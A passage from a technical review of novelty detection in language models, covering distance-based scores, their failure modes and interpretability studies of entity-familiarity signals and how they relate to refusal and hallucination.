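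The reference texts are almost never the pretraining data. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) calls it impractical to estimate the statistics needed for distance scores from a large language model's training data. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) write that a model may perform badly on parts of that data, so closeness to it would not guarantee a good answer.

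In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) applied the basic procedure to BERT and three sizes of Qwen3. One test used CLINC150, the same set of assistant requests that Liu and colleagues used to test SNGP. The other test took its familiar texts from SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, and its novel texts from other collections. The table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance.

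| Model | Assistant requests (CLINC150) | Film reviews (SST) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.965 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.951 |

On the requests, the largest model did about as well as the ordinary BERT that Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned with labels, which scored 0.897, but worse than their distance-aware version, which scored 0.969. Detection improved with model size on this test but not on film reviews, where BERT, the oldest of the four models, did best.

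Barkley and colleagues also tried a more flexible detector, ReSCOPED. It trains a small network on the reference hidden states to estimate how steeply their density rises or falls around any point and how quickly that slope changes. It flags a hidden state if the ratio of these two quantities is unusual. On film reviews, ReSCOPED's AUROC was 0.764 with Qwen3-0.6B and 0.949 with Qwen3-4B, where it almost matched the Mahalanobis distance. They conclude that the choice of detector matters less as models improve. Their evidence for language comes from two datasets and three sizes of one model family.

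Either score can be computed before the model starts its answer. ReSCOPED took 5.4 milliseconds per request with Qwen3-4B on a single graphics card. Barkley and colleagues also recomputed it after each token of a request, using the average of the hidden states so far. The first few scores were unstable because they were based on few tokens.

### Subtracting the distance from general text

The basic score is weaker when novel texts closely resemble familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned PEGASUS, a Google model for summarising text, on BBC news articles. When they gave it CNN articles, it sometimes produced the summary "All images are copyrighted".

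The baseline was *perplexity*, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the words of its own output. Its AUROC for separating the BBC articles from the CNN and Daily Mail articles was 0.424, so summaries of the unfamiliar articles tended to have lower perplexity. Mahalanobis distance, computed from the article's averaged hidden states, reached 0.651 on the same task and 0.995 on casual dialogues.

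To improve on this, Ren and colleagues fitted a second mean and covariance, μ₀ and Σ₀, to 10,000 texts from C4, a broad collection of web pages. The *relative Mahalanobis distance* is the difference between two squared distances:

RMD(z) = d²(z; μ, Σ) − d²(z; μ₀, Σ₀)

Suppose the hidden state has two directions, and both sets of texts have mean 0 in each. In the first direction, the familiar texts have variance 1 and the web texts have variance 100, so a deviation of 3 contributes 9 − 9/100 = 8.91 to the relative distance. In the second direction, both have variance 1, so the same deviation contributes 9 − 9 = 0. Directions in which the web texts vary about as much as the familiar texts therefore add little to the relative distance. Using the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828 for CNN and the Daily Mail, and from 0.799 to 0.930 for a mixture of 38 news publications.

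Distances computed from the hidden states of the generated summary worked even better on CNN and the Daily Mail, with an AUROC of 0.944 for the ordinary distance and 0.958 for the relative one. Ren and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of a flawed summary, such as one that repeats itself, are very different from those of a human-written summary.

They also trained a simple classifier to tell the BBC articles from the web texts and used its output as a novelty score. It reached 0.997 on CNN and the Daily Mail from the article alone. However, it gave similar scores to news from other publishers and to dialogues, whereas the relative distance placed that news between the BBC articles and the dialogues. That ordering helps a user who wants to accept mildly unfamiliar articles and reject the rest.

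The correction can also make detection worse. Ren and colleagues trained a model to translate English into French and tested it on sentences from eight other sources, as well as noisy Reddit comments. The relative distance helped on most of them, but on legal texts the AUROC fell from 0.511 to 0.389. Of all the test sets, the legal texts shared the largest proportion of individual words with the training data. Although they came from a different source, the relative distance tended to rate them as more familiar than test sentences from the same source as the training data.

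### What averaging hides

Mean pooling can remove a difference that is obvious in the individual tokens. *AP-OOD* gives an example with texts of two tokens, each with a hidden state of two numbers. In familiar texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In novel texts, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

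The method replaces the plain average with *attention pooling*, which gives some tokens more weight than others. It starts from the fact that the squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum of squared differences along a set of directions wⱼ:

d²(z̄) = Σⱼ (wⱼ·z̄ − wⱼ·μ)²

For each direction w, attention pooling computes an average of the tokens, weighting a token with hidden state z in proportion to exp(β w·z). It pools the reference data the same way to get the comparison value. If β = 0, all tokens have equal weight, and if there are also as many directions as the hidden state has dimensions, the result is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

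In the example, take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. For a familiar text, w·z is 2 for one token and −2 for the other, so the first gets 98% of the weight, and the pooled value along w is 1.93. For a novel text, w·z is 0 for both tokens, so the pooled value is 0, and the two kinds of text are now easy to tell apart. AP-OOD learns the vectors w from familiar texts alone by making those texts' distances small, with a penalty that stops w from shrinking to zero.

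The researchers repeated the summarisation experiment with PEGASUS. For novel articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the AUROC rose from 0.690 with the Mahalanobis distance to 0.975 with AP-OOD. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the BBC articles, the share of novel articles also accepted fell from 92% to 13%. The gain was much smaller in translation, where the average AUROC over eight test sets, using the hidden states of the output, rose from 0.715 to 0.774. Perplexity alone reached 0.723. The researchers say perplexity does better in translation than in summarisation because an English sentence has few good translations, so low probabilities suggest that something is wrong, whereas an article has many good summaries, so the probabilities are spread out even when the model is working well.

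Another way to keep token-level information is to compute a distance for every token and average the distances. If the reference data have mean 0 and variance 1, two tokens at 3 and −3 average to the reference mean, but their squared distances average to 9. Vazhentsev and colleagues applied this idea to answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to identify bad answers rather than novel inputs. They tested the scores by rejecting the highest-scoring answers first. Their measure of success is 0 if this works no better than rejecting answers at random and 1 if the order is ideal.

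Distances between pooled answers scored around zero or below on nearly every dataset. Averaged token distances did better on all but one dataset, usually when taken from the middle layers. For reference data, Vazhentsev and colleagues used only tokens from answers that had passed a correctness check, which raised the score by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets compared with using all answers. The method therefore measures distance from the model's correct answers more than from its usual inputs.

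Their full method uses a regression, trained on graded answers, to combine the distances from all layers with the probability of the answer. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, one version scored 0.816 with Llama, compared with 0.405 for the answer's probability alone. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, it scored 0.353, compared with 0.277. When the researchers trained the regression on other datasets instead, its score fell to 0.681 on MMLU and to 0.122 on TruthfulQA, where it was now worse than the probability alone. Some of what the regression learned about distances applied only to the datasets it was trained on, so it is least dependable on unfamiliar questions, where a user would most want it.

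### Change between layers

Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, developed a score called BLOOD that needs no reference texts at all. It measures how strongly a small change in the hidden state at one layer would alter the hidden state at the next. If h is the hidden state at layer l and h′ the one at layer l + 1, the score is the sum of all the squared derivatives:

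φ(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂h′ᵢ / ∂hⱼ)²

For a hidden state of two numbers, a layer that doubles both numbers has φ = 2² + 2² = 8, and a layer that halves both has φ = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. For a hidden state of 768 numbers there are about 590,000 derivatives, so the researchers estimated the sum of their squares. They multiplied the matrix of derivatives by a random vector on each side and squared the result. The average of these squares over many random pairs approaches φ, and they used 50 pairs.

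BLOOD is based on the idea that fine-tuning smooths the path between layers for text like the training data but leaves it rough for other text. Jelenić and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two relatives of BERT, on eight text-classification tasks and used sentences from a large news collection as novel inputs. On a patent task with ELECTRA, BLOOD's AUROC was 0.967, compared with 0.786 for the highest class probability. But the Mahalanobis distance, which requires reference data, beat BLOOD in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, so such data were worth using where available.

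BLOOD worked less well when the model was fine-tuned on an easier task. When the researchers cut the patent task down to two classes, BLOOD's AUROC with ELECTRA fell from 0.967 to 0.717. They found that fine-tuning on hard tasks can make the path for unfamiliar text rougher as well as smoothing the path for familiar text, while fine-tuning on easy tasks leaves the path for unfamiliar text mostly unchanged. Since the signal comes from fine-tuning, there is little reason to expect BLOOD to show what is novel relative to pretraining.

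The comparison also depended on the type of novelty. In a test of semantic shift, with some newsgroup topics as familiar and others as novel, BLOOD scored 0.616 with RoBERTa and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.720. In a test closer to covariate shift, the familiar texts were film reviews and the novel ones were Yelp reviews of businesses. BLOOD scored 0.627 with RoBERTa and 0.594 with ELECTRA, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.594 and 0.393. The 0.393 means that the Yelp reviews tended to lie closer to the familiar film reviews than other film reviews did. Jelenić and colleagues point out that Yelp reviews are longer and contain more clues to the writer's opinion, which made them easier to classify than the training texts.

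### When the score measures length

Text length can change a distance score even when the content is equally familiar. If a text's token representations were independent draws from one source, the variance of their average would be inversely proportional to the number of tokens. The average for a 5-token text would have four times the variance of the average for a 20-token text, so short texts would land far from the mean more often. Real tokens are not independent, but if the novel texts in a test are much shorter or longer than the familiar ones, the detector may still be measuring little besides length.

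Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested for this with Qwen3-0.6B on four collections. Toxic conversations with a chatbot counted as novel against non-toxic ones (ToxicChat), jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its rules) against harmless prompts, hateful tweets against ordinary tweets, and spam against ordinary text messages. These texts are novel relative to the reference texts but not to pretraining data. To control for length, Saghir grouped the texts by number of tokens and drew equal numbers of familiar and novel texts from each group.

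Length matching had the largest effect on D²H, a score that other researchers designed for model-generated text and Saghir adapted to inputs. D²H combines how widely a text's tokens are scattered around their average with how far the most attended tokens move between layers. After length matching, its AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.530, close to chance, on the text messages and from 0.836 to 0.455 on the jailbreaks. Before matching, the spam messages were on average 2.3 times as long as the ordinary ones, and the jailbreaks were 3.3 times as long as the harmless prompts, so a word count could have separated them about as well.

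Other scores responded differently when the texts were matched by length. On the text messages, a score based on comparisons with selected reference texts fell only from 0.890 to 0.828, and one based on the change in distance from layer to layer rose from 0.528 to 0.805. Differences in length can therefore hide a signal as well as produce a false one. Matching also discards texts whose lengths occur in only one group. Only 30% of the text messages remained, so the matched figures describe messages of medium length and may not hold for very long spam.

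Length could affect published results in the same way. Barkley and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.856 on CLINC150 with Qwen3-0.6B. Saghir tested the same model on the same collection, but matched the texts by word count and measured the distance to the ten nearest reference texts, and got an AUROC of 0.668. The two experiments also used different distance measures and different samples, so length may explain only part of the gap.

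### Useful features, reversed rankings

Saghir's main experiment computed its distance score from nine numbers that summarise how the hidden states change through the model, rather than from the hidden state at one layer. Some measure how far the hidden states turn from one layer to the next, others how the variation among tokens grows or shrinks, and others how the output of attention compares with that of the other main part of each layer. The score is the Mahalanobis distance between a text's nine numbers and those of 200 to 250 familiar texts.

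After length matching, this distance separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.742 on texts Saghir had set aside. On hateful tweets, it reached only 0.444, so a hateful tweet was more likely than not to have a smaller distance than an ordinary one. The nine numbers did contain information about hatefulness, since a linear classifier trained on them with labelled examples reached 0.644 on the same tweets. On ToxicChat, the classifier reached 0.656 and the distance 0.457, although the distance's result could be due to chance.

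The reversal has a geometric explanation. For any group of points, the average squared distance from the reference mean μ splits exactly into two parts:

average of d²(z, μ) = d²(c, μ) + spread of the group around c

Here c is the centre of the group, and the spread is the average squared distance of its members from c. Both terms use the covariance matrix of the familiar texts. A group can lie off-centre and still have a small average distance if its members are tightly packed.

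A one-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the familiar texts have centre 0 and variance 1, and the novel texts have centre 0.6 and variance 0.25. The average squared distance from 0 is 1 for the familiar texts but only 0.6² + 0.25 = 0.61 for the novel ones, so by distance the novel texts look more familiar. If both groups follow bell curves, the distance has an AUROC of about 0.45. If we know that the novel texts lie to the right, we can use a classifier that ranks the points by position instead, and its AUROC is 0.70. With a threshold at a distance of 2, the distance detector flags about 5% of familiar texts and 0.3% of novel ones.

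The results on Saghir's four tasks fit this account. The table shows the differences in the centre term and the spread term between novel and familiar texts (novel minus familiar) on the held-out, length-matched data.

| Novel texts | Difference in centre | Difference in spread | Sum | AUROC of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | +0.382 | −2.075 | −1.693 | 0.444 |
| Toxic conversations | +0.734 | −2.437 | −1.702 | 0.457 |
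| Jailbreaks | +4.064 | −1.078 | +2.986 | 0.657 |
| Spam | +5.089 | +4.335 | +9.424 | 0.742 |

In all four tasks, the centre of the novel texts was farther from the reference mean. On the two tasks with a reversal, the novel texts were also more tightly packed, which lowered their distance scores more than the farther centre raised them. Saghir did not establish why they were more tightly packed. Hateful tweets may be less varied than other tweets, but the way the collections were assembled could also be responsible.

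To test whether spread changes the ranking, Saghir moved each novel point towards or away from the centre of its group until the two groups had the same spread, without moving the centres. In the one-dimensional example, this means doubling the novel texts' distances from 0.6, which raises the AUROC from 0.45 to 0.55. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 for the hateful tweets and from 0.457 to 0.572 for the toxic conversations. Spam had been more scattered than the ordinary messages, and equal spread lowered its AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636, so part of the success on spam had come from its variety. This adjustment can't be used to fix the score, because it requires labels for the novel texts and may create combinations of numbers that no real text would produce.

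A group's average distance also doesn't determine how its individual texts rank. In a test on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, the toxic comments had an AUROC of 0.467. With equal spread, their average squared distance became larger than that of the harmless comments, but the AUROC rose only to 0.488, which was not a statistically significant change.

Saghir had picked the nine numbers from 21 candidates using labelled examples, which might have produced the reversal by accident. When Saghir repeated the selection four times, each time leaving out the task used for testing, all four rankings kept their direction. The direction also held in 19 of 20 combinations of task and model across five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Saghir fixed the method before processing the test data for the Civil Comments test and a test on irony. On the irony task, with ordinary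 tweets as the familiar texts, the distance scored 0.435 and a classifier trained with labels scored 0.614. An earlier, smaller test on Civil Comments had been inconclusive.

The reversal also appeared when Saghir replaced these nine numbers with a more conventional score, the distance from a text's averaged last-layer hidden states to those of the nearest reference texts. On the toxic conversations, this score had an AUROC of 0.302, an even stronger reversal, though from only 62 conversations of each kind.

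Most tasks showed no such reversal. The distance based on the nine numbers was clearly better than chance on five of ten other collections, including encyclopedia topics (0.792) and prompt injections (0.711), which are instructions hidden in a model's input. Results on the other five were inconclusive. Distances between the last layer's hidden states did well on some changes of topic, with an AUROC of 0.904 for telling sports news from world news. Toxic text does not always cause a reversal either, since Ganguly and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.944 on it with a different model and reference set. However, a user cannot tell from the familiar data whether a new task will show a reversal.

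Several simple repairs help in some cases and hurt in others. Reversing the score turns an AUROC of 0.444 into 0.556, but the user needs labelled examples to know when to reverse it. A detector could instead flag any distance that is unusually large or small for a familiar text. This raised the AUROC from 0.468 to 0.502 on Civil Comments but lowered it from 0.831 to 0.691 on spam.

Rescaling the vectors is another option. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found that the performance of Mahalanobis distance on image models varies greatly with how the model was trained, and proposed dividing each hidden state by a power of its length:

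z → z / ‖z‖^β

Setting β = 0 leaves the hidden state unchanged, and setting β = 1 gives every hidden state a length of 1. Values in between shrink the differences in length without removing them. Janiak and colleagues choose β from familiar data alone and usually get better results than with a fixed value. Saghir centred the nine numbers for Civil Comments on the familiar texts and then applied the β = 1 version, and the AUROC rose from 0.467 to 0.521. The improvement is real, but the new score is not clearly better than chance.

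### Why no score works for every novelty

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that every detector that scores one input at a time does no better than chance against some kinds of novelty, even with perfect knowledge of the familiar data. The proof assumes only that different inputs can share the same score.

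The proof relies on a score reducing each input to a single number. Any score divides the possible inputs into sets that share a value. A new source of data can produce each value as often as the familiar source does, but with different inputs from each set, or the same inputs in different proportions. The scores from the two sources then have the same distribution, so at any threshold the detector flags the same share of familiar and novel inputs, and its AUROC is 0.5.

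Such a source is easy to construct for the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose each familiar hidden state consists of two independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The novel source draws a point in the same way, then rotates it about the origin until its two numbers are equal and positive. For example, (3, 4) becomes about (3.54, 3.54), which is also at a distance of 5. The novel points all lie on one line, which would be obvious in a plot, but their distances from the mean have exactly the same distribution as those of familiar points. A different score could detect the line, but it would fail on another source.

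The theorem shows that every score fails in some cases, but not that those cases are common, so detection may still work in practice. It also implies that good results on several datasets can't establish that a detector works for novelty in general, and that every detector relies on some assumption about what novel inputs will be like. For a distance score, the assumption is that novel inputs lie farther from the mean than familiar ones do.

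It may seem that the density of familiar data should be enough, since an input that is improbable under the familiar source looks suspicious. But the best possible ranking depends on a ratio. If p(x) is the density of the familiar source at x and q(x) that of the novel one, then by a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no detector can do better than one that ranks inputs by

q(x) / p(x)

Familiar data determine p but not q. In the one-dimensional example with centres 0 and 0.6, the familiar density is about six times as high at 0.6 as at 2, so a distance score ranks 2 as more suspicious. But the ratio q/p is 2.4 at 0.6 and 0.3 at 2. If familiar and novel texts are equally common, a text at 0.6 is probably novel and a text at 2 is probably familiar. More reference texts would give a more accurate estimate of p but would not correct this mistake.

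A worse estimate of p can even give better detection. Zhang and colleagues took familiar images from a generator whose density they knew exactly, and used photographs of celebrities as the novel images. The true density gave an AUROC of 0.96. The density from a second generator, only partly trained to imitate the first, gave 0.98 because its errors happened to be larger on the celebrity photographs.

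The argument does not apply if the familiar source can never produce the novel inputs, because p is then zero for all of them and a perfect model of p would detect every one. Zhang and colleagues think this is the usual situation with real data, since a source of animal photographs would never produce a house number. On their view, the failures come from errors in the model of p, and these errors can be tiny. Suppose there are a million familiar items, all equally likely, and 10,000 novel ones with a true probability of zero. A model that wrongly moves 1% of the total probability to the novel items gives each of them a probability of 0.000001, slightly more than the 0.00000099 it gives each familiar item. Yet its average log-probability on familiar data drops only from −13.816 to −13.826, which would hardly show in an ordinary evaluation. A language model could therefore predict familiar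 text very well and still give some strange texts a higher probability than familiar ones.

The exception is little help for distance scores, because the bell curve behind the Mahalanobis distance is never zero. The relative distance comes closer to the ratio that matters. Up to a constant, a squared Mahalanobis distance is −2 times the logarithm of a bell curve's density, so the relative distance is twice the logarithm of p₀(x)/p(x), also up to a constant, where p₀ is the density of general web text. Ren and colleagues' method therefore uses web text as a stand-in for q. Web text was a good stand-in for dialogues and for news from other publishers, but a bad one for legal texts. A user who can describe the expected novelty can choose a better stand-in, but no one can estimate q for a novelty that no one has foreseen.

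## Internal signals that the model recognises what it is reading

A distance score compares an input with reference texts that a researcher has picked, so it rarely measures novelty relative to pretraining. Pretraining itself may produce a signal of that novelty. A language model can best continue "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" by recalling a fact, but if the name is unknown, it should spread its probability over several sports. These cases call for different computations, so we should expect hidden states to differ between names a model has learned something about and names it hasn't.

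### Splitting a hidden state into latents

Much of the evidence comes from *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. These directions are easier to interpret than the single numbers in a hidden state, which usually respond to many unrelated things. The dictionary has far more directions than the hidden state x has numbers. The SAE first computes how active each direction is and then rebuilds x from the active ones:

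a = JumpReLU(x · W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a · W_dec + b_dec

Each row of W_dec is the direction of one *latent*, and each number in a is the activation of one latent. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ close to x but adds a penalty for every active latent:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active latents)

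Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the hidden state as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both are exact, but the second option has the lower loss because it uses only one latent. Over many texts, the penalty for using more latents favours directions for things that recur as a unit, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers.

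An SAE offers little to a researcher who already knows what to detect. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which probes trained on SAE latents did no better than probes trained on hidden states. They argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody specified in advance. SAEs may still be of limited use for detecting novelty, because an SAE learns its dictionary from existing text. It may well have a latent for unfamiliar names, which are common in such text, but not for a kind of situation that never occurs there.

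### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for latents that respond to whether a model knows an entity, such as a basketball player, film, city or song. They took about 35,000 entities from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and had Google's Gemma 2 models complete statements about them, such as who directed a film. They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. These labels describe what a model can recall, which is not quite the same as what it has read. A player the model had read about a few times but retained nothing about would count as unknown.

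The researchers then applied existing SAEs to the hidden state of the last token in each name and gave every latent a *separation score*:

s = (share of unknown entities that activate it) − (share of known entities that activate it)

A latent active on 70% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones scores 0.65, the difference between the two shares. For latents that respond to known entities, the score is the known share minus the unknown share. To find latents that work for all four types of entity, the researchers ranked each one by its lowest score on any type. A latent that scores 0.9 on players but 0.1 on cities would therefore rank below one that scores 0.4 on every type.

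The latents that best separated known from unknown entities did so for players, films, cities and songs. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and the unknown-entity latent to "Turquoise Submarine". Separation scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B also had their best latents in the middle layers.

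Unknown names tend to contain improbable tokens, so the latents might respond to improbability alone. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text by correlating each latent's activation with the probability the model gave the token. The correlation was below 0.07 for both latents in all three models, although tokens that activated the unknown-entity latents tended to be somewhat less probable.

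A test on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended came closest to testing genuine novelty. The unknown-entity latent was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The known-entity latent was active on 6%, 22% and 13% respectively. The unknown-entity latent was active more often, as expected, but a detector that relied on it would miss almost half of the new songs in the Gemma models. Some of these misses may be justified, because a new song can share its title with an old one or with a common phrase.

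### Familiarity by degrees

If these signals reflect exposure during training, they should be stronger for names that appear more often in the training data. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested this with 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, and 240 invented ones with names of similar token length. The real entities covered ten levels of popularity, measured by views of their Polish Wikipedia pages. Brzezinka trained probes to tell the most popular entities from the invented ones, using the model's hidden state at the end of a short question about each.

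The probes separated real from invented names in all four model families tested. Among real entities, their scores also rose with popularity, but mainly in models trained extensively on Polish text. The average rank correlation was 0.28 to 0.57 in those models and at most 0.11 in Gemma 4 and Qwen3. Brzezinka also tested earlier versions of two of the Polish models, from before their additional Polish training. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. The models' architecture and size did not change, so this is good evidence that the signal depends on the text a model was trained on.

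Brzezinka's earlier *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that probes trained on one type of Polish entity also worked on others, so someone training a probe would not need examples of every type of unfamiliar name. Probes trained on Polish questions kept at least 96% of their AUROC on English questions about the same entities. On English questions about new entities, they kept 98–100% in Bielik, a Polish model family, but only 74–93% in Gemma 4.

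### From recognition to refusal

To find out whether these signals affect the model's answers, Ferrando and colleagues used *steering*, which adds a multiple of a latent's direction d to the hidden state while the model runs:

x_new = x + α · d

They steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on questions about unknown entities. Without steering, it refused to answer some of them for lack of information. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made it refuse nearly all of them, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-entity latent slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model invented details about a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. When the researchers altered the weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply.

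The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals. The SAEs were trained on the base models, so chat training seems to have linked refusal to a signal that pretraining had already produced.

Part of the effect comes from changes in attention. In Gemma 2 2B, some attention heads in later layers carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, such as "NBA" and "Clippers" from "Kawhi Leonard". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced this attention even for known names, so less information about the entity would reach the answer. It reduced attention significantly more than nine of ten random latents did in Gemma 2 2B and more than all ten in Llama, but more than only one in Gemma 2 9B.

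The latents had much less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given entity, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering changed this only slightly.

### A default refusal that recognition switches off

In 2025, researchers traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from Anthropic. They used a relative of the SAE to split the model's computation into interpretable features and mapped which features strengthen or weaken which others. For questions about people, the mechanism has three parts:

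1. Any message in the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology.
2. A personal name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. A name the model knows facts about activates "known entity" features, which suppress the features in both of the other groups.

When asked which sport the unknown "Michael Batkin" plays, the model gives its default response, an apology, because nothing suppresses it. With "Michael Jordan", the known-entity features suppress that default and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated these features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess.

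This arrangement explains one kind of hallucination, in which the model recognises a name but cannot recall the fact it was asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that other people had written. When asked the same about a less famous researcher, it replied that it could not name a paper. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-entity features, which was enough to suppress the refusal even though the model could not recall a correct title. When the researchers strongly inhibited those features, the model eventually refused.

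In this mechanism, unfamiliarity is mostly a default that remains when the model fails to recognise a name, much as the familiarity hypothesis proposes for image classifiers. But this account is incomplete. Activating the unknown-name features for Michael Jordan did not make the model refuse to answer, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have a noticeable effect.

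An informal replication, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, found no default refusal in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, as we would expect if chat training creates the default. It also found 106 features that were active for three famous people but not for invented ones. Removing them lowered the probability of "basketball" for Michael Jordan by 1.8%, compared with 7.0% for 535 random features. The random set was five times as large, so the comparison is uneven, but it provides no evidence that the shared features matter much to the answer.

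### What the signals do at natural strengths

Ferrando and colleagues steered the model by adding vectors about twice as long as the hidden state. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, point out that such a large change may affect refusal through pathways that the latent never activates at its ordinary values. They first reproduced the earlier results in Gemma 2 2B. On 800 entities, the known-entity latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity latent did so with an AUROC of 0.745. Strong steering raised refusals on questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%.

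They then changed the unknown-entity latent only at the last token of the name. Setting it to a high value within its natural range changed the refusal rate by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it to the much higher value that the original steering reached raised the refusal rate by 12 points.

In a further test, Che and Li paired questions about known and unknown entities and exchanged the latent's natural values between them. Write Y(question, value) for the refusal rate when the latent has a given value, K and U for questions about known and unknown entities, and k and u for the latent's natural values on them. Then

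transferred = [Y(K, u) − Y(K, k)] / [Y(U, u) − Y(K, k)]

removed = [Y(U, u) − Y(U, k)] / [Y(U, u) − Y(K, k)]

Suppose the model refuses 10% of questions about known entities and 40% about unknown ones. If copying in the value u raises the refusal rate for known entities from 10% to 13%, the latent transfers a tenth of the gap. The researchers ran the same test on the full direction between the average hidden states of known and unknown entities. For comparison, they included a set of 147 features that help a small model match singular and plural verbs to their subjects.

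| What the researchers exchanged | Model | Share transferred | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Verb-agreement features | Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

None of the four effects for the single latents was statistically distinguishable from zero. The verb features show that the method can detect a representation that accounts for nearly all of an effect. The results for the full directions fall between those for the single latents and the verb features. In Llama, the direction's value is almost enough to produce the refusals, but removing it hardly reduces them. Other parts of the model may carry the same information and compensate for the loss, so a small reduction doesn't prove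 that the model doesn't use the direction.

A test on names suggests the same. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used an entity's common name instead of a rare alias. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the alias recovered 10.6 points of this gain, but copying only the known-entity latent recovered none, so the hidden state contained useful information that this latent did not.

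*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) also found that detecting an invented entity and refusing to discuss it involve different directions. In Gemma 2 2B, probes separated 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from 50 about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. Some of this separation was easy, because the length of a name's initial vector, before any layer had processed it, was enough to classify with 83% accuracy. But one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993.

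When Galeone and colleagues amplified an SAE latent for unrecognised names up to 50 times, the model refused no more often than before. Their main detection direction lay at about 83° to the direction that produces refusals, so moving the hidden state along one hardly moves it along the other. A direction tilted 15° from detection towards refusal made the model refuse 60–73% of invented items in a harder test. The researchers warn against reading too much into the 83° angle, because two directions that both detected invented entities almost perfectly were also about that far apart. Any one detection direction is therefore only one of many that would work.

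Steering along a full direction can be more effective in other models. Brzezinka steered Gemma 4 12B along a familiarity direction at one layer. Steering one way raised refusals about well-known people and places from 24% to 100%, and steering the other way lowered refusals about unknown ones from 73% to 0%. Without steering, the model refused questions about seven of 42 well-known athletes, mostly those with the weakest familiarity signals. Among unfamiliar athletes, the signal barely predicted which questions the model would refuse. Familiarity therefore seems to influence refusal, but many individual cases depend on other information.

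### Models that answer anyway

Only one of the twelve models Brzezinka tested, Gemma 4 12B, ever refused to answer. Qwen3-14B's internal representations distinguished real Polish names from invented ones, but the model still confidently made up answers to questions about obscure people. Even for the most popular tenth of the entities, only 16% of its answers were correct. Whether a model acts on unfamiliarity therefore depends on its later training.

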